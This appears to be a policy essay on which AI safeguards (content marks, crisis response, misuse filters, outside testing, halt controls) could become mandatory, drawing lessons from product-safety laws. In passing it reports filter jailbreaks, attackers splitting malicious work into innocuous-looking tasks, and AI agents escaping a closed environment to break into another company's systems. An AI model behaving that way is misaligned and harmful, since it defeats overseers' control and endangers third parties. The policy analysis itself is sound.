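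Low cost is a weaker explanation. The White House budget office classed the dresser rule as "major", which usually means an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year, while the interlock was inexpensive and still failed. The total cost probably matters less than whether buyers notice it, and they would easily have noticed the cheapest saws doubling in price.

Of the possible explanations, industry consent best fits the outcomes. Manufacturers supported the garage door and dresser laws, opposed the saw bill, and accepted AEB until the government asked for more than most cars could do. But consent often followed a threat. Garage door opener manufacturers faced different requirements in several states, and furniture manufacturers faced a CPSC rule due to take effect within months. Consent can also mean a weaker requirement, as Trumka thought it had for dressers. Six cases are too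 few to establish a general pattern, but they suggest that advocates should give an industry a reason to prefer a statute to the alternative.

### AI laws in December 2026

| Law | Status | Safeguard | Who must comply | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Testing, and steps to reduce serious risks | Developers | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
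| EU AI Act, generated content | Applies from August 2026 | Content marks | Providers of AI generators | 3% or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Halt control | Providers of those systems | 3% or €15 million |
| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Content marks and visible labels | AI services and online platforms | Left to other laws |
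| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure of precautions and outside testing | Developers of the largest models | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Crisis response | Operators of companion chatbots | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 942 | Start moved to August 2026 | Content marks | Generators with over a million monthly users | $5,000 per violation per day |
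| New York RAISE Act | Due to start in January 2027 | Disclosure of precautions | Large developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Halt control and outside audits | Developers of models costing over $100 million | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |

The laws that require a particular safeguard mostly concern marking AI-generated content and crisis response. These safeguards are fairly inexpensive, and many companies already had some form of them. The laws on the most capable models rely more on disclosure. California and New York require large developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risk, but let them decide most of what to do.

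#### Content marks

China has the broadest requirement, though the Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies issued it, not the legislature. AI services must put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks in the content itself, so a screenshot can remove the only hidden label that is required.

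California's SB 942, which covers images, video and audio but not text, requires a more durable mark. The hidden mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free tool that detects their own marks. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small amount for the largest companies.

The California law also tries to deal with altered models. A provider that learns a licensee has removed a model's ability to add the marks must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Starting in January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars websites that host models for download from knowingly offering a generator that leaves out the marks. This restricts the distribution of open-weight models but doesn't affect existing copies.

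The EU's requirement also covers text, and the marks must be effective and robust "as far as technically feasible." In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give generators already on sale until December to comply. All three governments require a mark, but the EU's feasibility wording leaves much room to dispute how many edits the mark must survive.

#### Crisis response and age checks

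SB 243 followed a path much like the garage door law's. Megan Garcia, whose suit over her son's death is the leading chatbot case, campaigned for it. The law bars companion chatbots in California from talking to users unless the operator has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. The operator must publish the protocol, and anyone injured by a violation can sue. New York has had a similar requirement for AI companions since November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

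Legislators also weakened SB 243 with late amendments to win agreement, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then withdrew its support. The law requires a protocol but doesn't set a test of how well the chatbot recognises someone in danger. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This first public count will be useful, but a large number could mean either that the safeguard works well or that it interrupts people who don't need it.

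The law gives extra protection to users the operator knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. It doesn't require the operator to find out who is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to ask. Another California law, AB 1043, partly fills this gap. From January 2027, it will require phone and computer operating systems to ask for the user's age during setup and pass an age range to apps. Nobody has to verify the answer, so a child can get around the age check with a false date of birth or a parent's device.

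Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other listed dangers. Newsom feared it would amount to a ban on children using these products at all. Strict age checks might also meet some of the resistance that ended the interlock, because every adult would have to prove their age to protect a minority of users.

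#### Filters, outside testing and halt controls

No US statute directly requires a misuse filter on a general-purpose model. The EU AI Act comes closest, by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks. Developers that sign the Act's code of practice are also expected to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

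SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model of that size, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can comply by reporting that none did. But a developer also violates the law if it doesn't follow its own plan, so it can't skip a filter or an outside test that the plan promises.

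This usefully turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but it could also discourage companies from making demanding promises. The penalty is also modest: for a company with $10 billion in revenue, a million dollars is 0.01 percent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. A threshold based on computing power will also miss models that become equally dangerous with less of it.

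SB 1047, the earlier California bill, would have gone much further. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have needed an outside audit each year, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. The shutdown requirement didn't cover copies controlled by others, so it would not by itself have banned open-weight releases.

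Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but a weak reason to leave the largest models uncovered. The politics resembled the saw bill's, since several of the biggest developers opposed the AI bill and nobody had a finished test for an unreasonable risk. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which has no shutdown or audit requirement.

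New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with requirements closer to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

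No AI law in force seems to require a general halt control, now that the EU's high-risk rules are postponed. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, partly because the technical standards were late. Unlike the 1990 garage door act, the AI Act set a deadline without ensuring that someone would finish the tests by then.

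### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law replaced state requirements in the product cases too, but Congress put a national requirement in their place. The garage door act also let states keep rules that protected people at least as well as the federal one. The first big attempt to override state AI laws included no national requirement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. A later attempt to add an override to the annual defence bill also failed.

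In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so laws like SB 53 stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Congress does not seem to have overridden them as of early December 2026.

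Companies reasonably argue that following fifty sets of state rules would be expensive. The opener makers had the same problem, and a national requirement solved it. AI developers would have a stronger case for overriding state rules if they supported a federal law with safeguards at least as strong as California's.

Congress has passed at least one narrow AI safety requirement. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI forgeries, within 48 hours of a valid request. The bill addressed harm to identifiable teenage victims, set a simple requirement and had support from large technology companies. But it deals with forgeries after they appear, and doesn't require AI-generated content to be marked or models to have filters.

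The most far-reaching federal proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit products instead of requiring safeguards in them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a critical article in the magazine Reason (November 2026).

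The proposed ban on superintelligence has almost none of the features that helped the product laws pass. The victims are hypothetical, the developers would lose their main business, and there is no agreed test for superintelligence. The magazine's objection that the listed traits would cover AI already in use is partly about the missing test. A supporter could answer that waiting for victims makes no sense if the harm might be irreversible. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That would be easier to define, but legislators would still have to distinguish building better AI from the ordinary use of AI to write code at AI companies.

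## Which route fits which AI safeguard

The five AI safeguards need more than one route to becoming mandatory. Content marks are already mandatory in Europe, and US states are making crisis response mandatory one by one. Misuse filters could prevent the most harm, but they are the hardest to write into law.

The earlier cases suggest six questions to ask about each safeguard. Can different laboratories repeat the same test? Is there a record of harm to identifiable people? Is the cost tolerable? Has a standards body finished a standard? Does a public body have the power to act? Is there an organised opponent? By 2017 the table saw brake had a good test and a long injury record, but no standard required it, and the saw makers opposed the rule throughout.

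### Content marks

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Google started before any law required it, while Anthropic started when the European Union's marking duty took effect. Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice on marking, and Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 mark their output from the first day, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The marks apply "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", the company said in Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic says it can't reliably limit them to Europe, so the European law also changed what Claude users get in other countries.

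A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. When several tokens would sound equally natural, Claude uses a secret key to pick among them, according to The Free Press Journal. A reader sees ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match the key more often than they would by chance. According to Android Authority, the method works poorly on short passages and on factual ones, which leave the model fewer choices. Anthropic's key detects only Claude's text, so an editor checking a document against every large model would need a detector from each company.

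Most of the six answers are favourable. A tester can apply the same list of edits to every company's marks, and marking takes little computation. The EU, China and California all have laws that require marks, and no large developer seems to be fighting the requirement itself. There is a finished specification for signed files but not for text watermarks. Forged images and voices have identifiable victims, but it is harder to name anyone hurt because a press release lacked a label. The drawback users will notice is false suspicion. Axios points out that a press office could use Claude only to tidy or translate a human draft and end up with an AI signature on it.

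Legislation is therefore the right route, and the main remaining task is to specify which edits a mark must survive and who can read it. The weakness is that forgers can use an open-weight model that adds no mark. The marking duty would be more valuable if one shared detector could read every large company's marks. If tests showed that a quick rewording by another model erased most text marks, legislators should probably drop text and keep the duty for images, video and sound.

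### Crisis response and age checks

Most large chatbot companies have adopted some version of this safeguard. OpenAI has parental controls, and in January 2026 it began estimating ChatGPT users' ages to apply stricter settings to likely minors. Anthropic requires Claude app users to be adults, and shows helpline details when a classifier detects that someone may be at risk.

The record of harm is stronger here than for any other AI safeguard, because the lawsuits name the people who died. The need is also large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of its 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.

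Companies can already run useful tests. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk, but only 86 percent of the time in longer conversations. If a law required only single-message tests, a model could pass and still fail some users in long conversations. No standards body seems to have finished a standard for either kind of test.

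Few people oppose crisis response as such, but age checks have organised opponents. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has challenged several state age-check laws in court, mostly on free-speech grounds. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, which gives legislators some scope to require them. Requiring them for a general chatbot would be harder to defend, because most of what it offers is suitable for teenagers.

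State legislatures are the best route, with lawsuits by families and attorneys general to keep up the pressure. If enough states pass different requirements, the companies may come to prefer one national law, as the garage door opener makers did. The most likely failure is that states keep requiring a written protocol and never set a level of performance. Legislators could fix that by adopting a test in which clinicians grade long conversations. If a court ruled that a chatbot's replies are fully protected speech, it would be much harder to require particular replies, and advocates would do better to focus on age checks and parental alerts.

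### Misuse filters

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders with some of the filters lifted. When a filter blocks a request to Fable, a weaker model answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic still used this arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) stated that the safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to build good filters, whereas saw makers could sell as many saws as they liked without adding a brake.

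Three days after the June release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

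The people involved disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Dozens of security practitioners thought the order was misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. But by Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, judged both the old and new filters extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department shut down a model whose safeguards another part rated highly, which can easily happen when nobody has agreed how to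 measure a filter's failure.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that could help. It would score each jailbreak, or method of getting past a filter, on four things:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

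On this scale, the Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first item, since weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could use these scores to decide whether a developer must fix a filter within days or can wait for the next update. Because the companies would be writing the scale they are judged by, CAISI or a similar body ought to check the scores.

Large developers can afford filters, but filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get past a margin of safety before it reaches anything dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and the new June filter flagged even more ordinary coding work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about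 85 percent, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A rule fixing the original settings would have kept many harmless questions blocked. Anthropic also doubled the staff working on the cybersecurity filters in the month before the launch, which a small developer could not do.

There is some record of harm from AI misuse, mostly in cybersecurity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The attackers posed as employees of a security firm and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. There is still no comparable record for biological weapons.

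Anthropic took its most demanding voluntary step on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could get longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). No big saw maker held back a saw because it lacked a brake. But Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough, and competitors don't have to do the same.

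In Europe, a mandate is most likely to come from the Commission, which can already judge whether a particular model's filters are adequate. In the United States, it is most likely to come from a statute that gives CAISI a deadline to finish a test and requires developers to pass it. The June order showed that export controls can force a developer to strengthen a filter, but they are a poor substitute for a rule because the order took the model away from all its users and set no standard for restoring access. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has asked for mandatory testing on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other risks, so at least one leading developer would support such a law.

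A mandate is most likely to fail because of open-weight models. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable on the Amazon tasks. A filter on Fable does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The case for a mandate would become much stronger if developers learned to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, or if those models stayed well behind in the abilities that matter. If open-weight models catch up without such protection, governments would do better to spend the effort on vaccines, patching software and screening DNA orders.

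### Testing by outsiders

By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had contracts with outside evaluators, and governments were testing some models. After the June order, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the filters meant to contain them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their wider release in July.

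Amodei thinks one company's good practice can spread without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

The table saw is a discouraging precedent, because SawStop sold the brake for two decades and the only big maker to offer a competing system soon had to withdraw it. But AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, and no patent stops one developer from copying another's testing programme. OpenAI named its outside assessors about a month after Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access. That timing fits Amodei's theory, although public criticism of both companies may have been as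 much of a reason.

Outside testing costs little compared with training a model, and a growing record of failures strengthens the case for requiring it. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists serious cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute failed to contain AI agents. In one case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Mackenzie Arnold, who leads LawAI's US policy work, concluded that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports, with investigators who can follow them up.

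A federal statute is the most promising route, and now is a good time to pursue one because some of the companies it would bind are asking for it. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence also advocates embedded evaluators. The consequences of a bad test result are more likely to meet opposition than testing itself.

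A statute would probably go wrong at the same point. Congress could require a test without defining what counts as failing, and companies would then collect reports and release the models anyway. If a law instead let an agency block a release and guaranteed that evaluators keep their access after a critical report, outside testing could become the strongest of the five safeguards. It would also help enforce the others, since somebody has to check the filters and the halt controls.

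### Halt controls

Many chatbots and coding agents have a stop button, but no large developer seems to have published how long its agents keep acting after someone presses it. Anthropic cut off every user of two models once the June order took effect, so a company can evidently shut down a model it hosts. The breach at Hugging Face was the harder case, because the agents were already acting on another company's computers.

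A halt control is easy to test, should be cheap, and interferes very little with ordinary use, but no group is demanding one. No family has sued over a missing stop button. The developers who fought California's SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, objected to much more than that requirement. Human oversight is on the European standards writers' list of subjects, but the rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

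The European standard is still the best route, because it would set the test first and the law would then give companies a reason to pass it. The drafters could easily require a stop button without specifying a stopping time, and further delay is likely. A serious incident in which a company visibly failed to stop its own agent would change the politics, as two children's deaths did for garage door openers. It would be better if a few developers published their stopping times before any such incident, so that the drafters had a number to start from.

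| | Content marks | Crisis response and age checks | Misuse filters | Outside testing | Halt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by late 2026 | Google and Anthropic for text, and others for images | Most large chatbots, in different forms | Large developers, on models they host | Anthropic and OpenAI, by contract | Stop buttons are common, stopping times unpublished |
| Repeatable test | For ordinary edits, not forgery | For age checks, and partly for crisis response | Partly | No | Yes, but little used |
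| Record of harm | Forged images and voices | Strong | Some for cyberattacks, none for biological weapons | Containment failures in 2026 | Containment failures in 2026 |
| Tolerable cost | Yes | Yes for crisis response, disputed for age checks | Yes for large developers | Yes | Yes |
| Finished standard | For signed files only | No | No | No | No |
| Body with power to act | European Commission, China, California | States | European Commission, and the US Commerce Department indirectly | European Commission | EU authorities, once the rules start |
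| Organised opponent | Weak | Strong on age checks | Open-weight developers, some security experts | Weak so far | Large developers in 2024 |
| Best route | Legislation, then a technical standard | State laws, backed by lawsuits | European enforcement, and a US statute | US statute | European standard |
| Likeliest failure | Forgers use unmarked models | A protocol with no pass mark | Attackers switch to open weights | A bad result has no consequence | Delay, or a button with no time limit |
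| What would change the judgement | A shared detector, or proof that rewording erases text marks | A test of long conversations, or a ruling on speech | Safer open-weight models, or dangerous ones that catch up | Power to block a release | A public failure to stop an agent |

### How far machinery is a guide

These judgements all rely on products such as saws and garage doors, but Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) look further back, to early machinery. In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, they argue that governments have usually waited for a disaster before regulating. A boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in 1905 led to rules for steam boilers, the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911 led to rules on sprinklers and exits, and the sinking of the Titanic led to rules on lifeboats and radios. They say that companies called large steam machines too complex for hurried regulation, and that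 AI companies now make similar excuses. They recommend regulating AI before it causes a disaster.

Boilers are a less reassuring precedent than this suggests, because they exploded often enough for engineers to learn from the wrecks, much as CPSC could learn from table saw injuries. The biggest difference between AI and table saws is probably that an AI-assisted biological attack could happen only once, with no earlier incidents to learn from.

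A US law of 1838 told inspectors to make sure that steamboat boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", and boats kept blowing up. In 1852 Congress required a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector pumps water into the boiler at high pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits but doesn't explode, because water hardly compresses. Hiring attackers to get past an AI system's filter can also expose a weakness without causing a disaster, although an attacker's skill is much harder to measure than water pressure. A statute that requires outside testing of AI without defining a failure seems to have the same flaw as the 1838 law.

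Another objection is that a model, unlike a saw, changes after it is released. Fable's filters changed twice in its first two months, so a certificate from June would have been out of date by August. That is a good reason to test continuously. Being able to change a model after release also favours AI mandates, because the repaired filter reached every Fable user as soon as the model came back. A company can weaken a filter just as quickly, so a rule has to cover how the model runs every day, not only its condition at release.

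The case for a mandate also depends on whom a safeguard protects. Mohorovic's argument about consumer choice has little force for filters and content marks, which mostly protect people who never chose the model. Filters therefore have a stronger case for a mandate than the saw brake had. They are also less likely to spread without one, because someone might pay extra for a saw that protects their own fingers, but few people will pay extra for a chatbot that refuses some of their requests to protect strangers.

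A country can enforce a saw rule at its borders much more easily than an AI rule. The United States kept Bosch's saws out with an import order, but anyone with an internet connection can download a model's weights. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that domestic measures can't make the risk from advanced AI very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The argument is mainly about losing control of superintelligent systems, but it also applies to filters against weapons. It applies much less to crisis response, since a state can regulate whoever runs a chatbot for its residents. It helps a little that only a small number of companies make the strongest models, because a few governments can regulate most of them, but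 those companies can also shape the rules together more easily.

Some critics reject the product comparison. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. Nothing in a request for a routine business email shows that the sender will add a link to a fake bank. Their argument is largely right about filters, and the attackers who split their work into innocent pieces exploited this problem. It doesn't apply to a halt control, which has to work whatever the agent is doing.

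Comparisons with other dangerous industries have similar problems. Kierans and colleagues accept Kapoor's criticism that nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI because governments control them centrally and physical limits constrain them. They instead compare AI with civilian nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security can be liable for harm that an intruder causes. They also cite Rismani and colleagues, who found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices uncover problems in machine learning but need continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Kierans and colleagues side with researchers who would match each legal tool to a type of harm rather than copy one industry's whole system. That seems right, and it is the reason for judging the five safeguards separately.

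Regulating a new machine too early is also a danger. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited the vehicles to two miles an hour in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, but the law also covered the light motor cars that arrived later, and Parliament didn't repeal the restrictions until 1896.

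One proposal described by LawAI tries to avoid this by tying a rule's start to the state of the technology. In its example, a limit on exporting risky models would begin a month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated tool could identify them for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of 1 percent or less. This would keep compliance cheap for small developers. But the proposal acknowledges that a secretary who disliked the rule could block it by never making the finding. An AI statute of this kind would need a fallback, as the garage door act had, such as a date on which the rule starts even without a finding.
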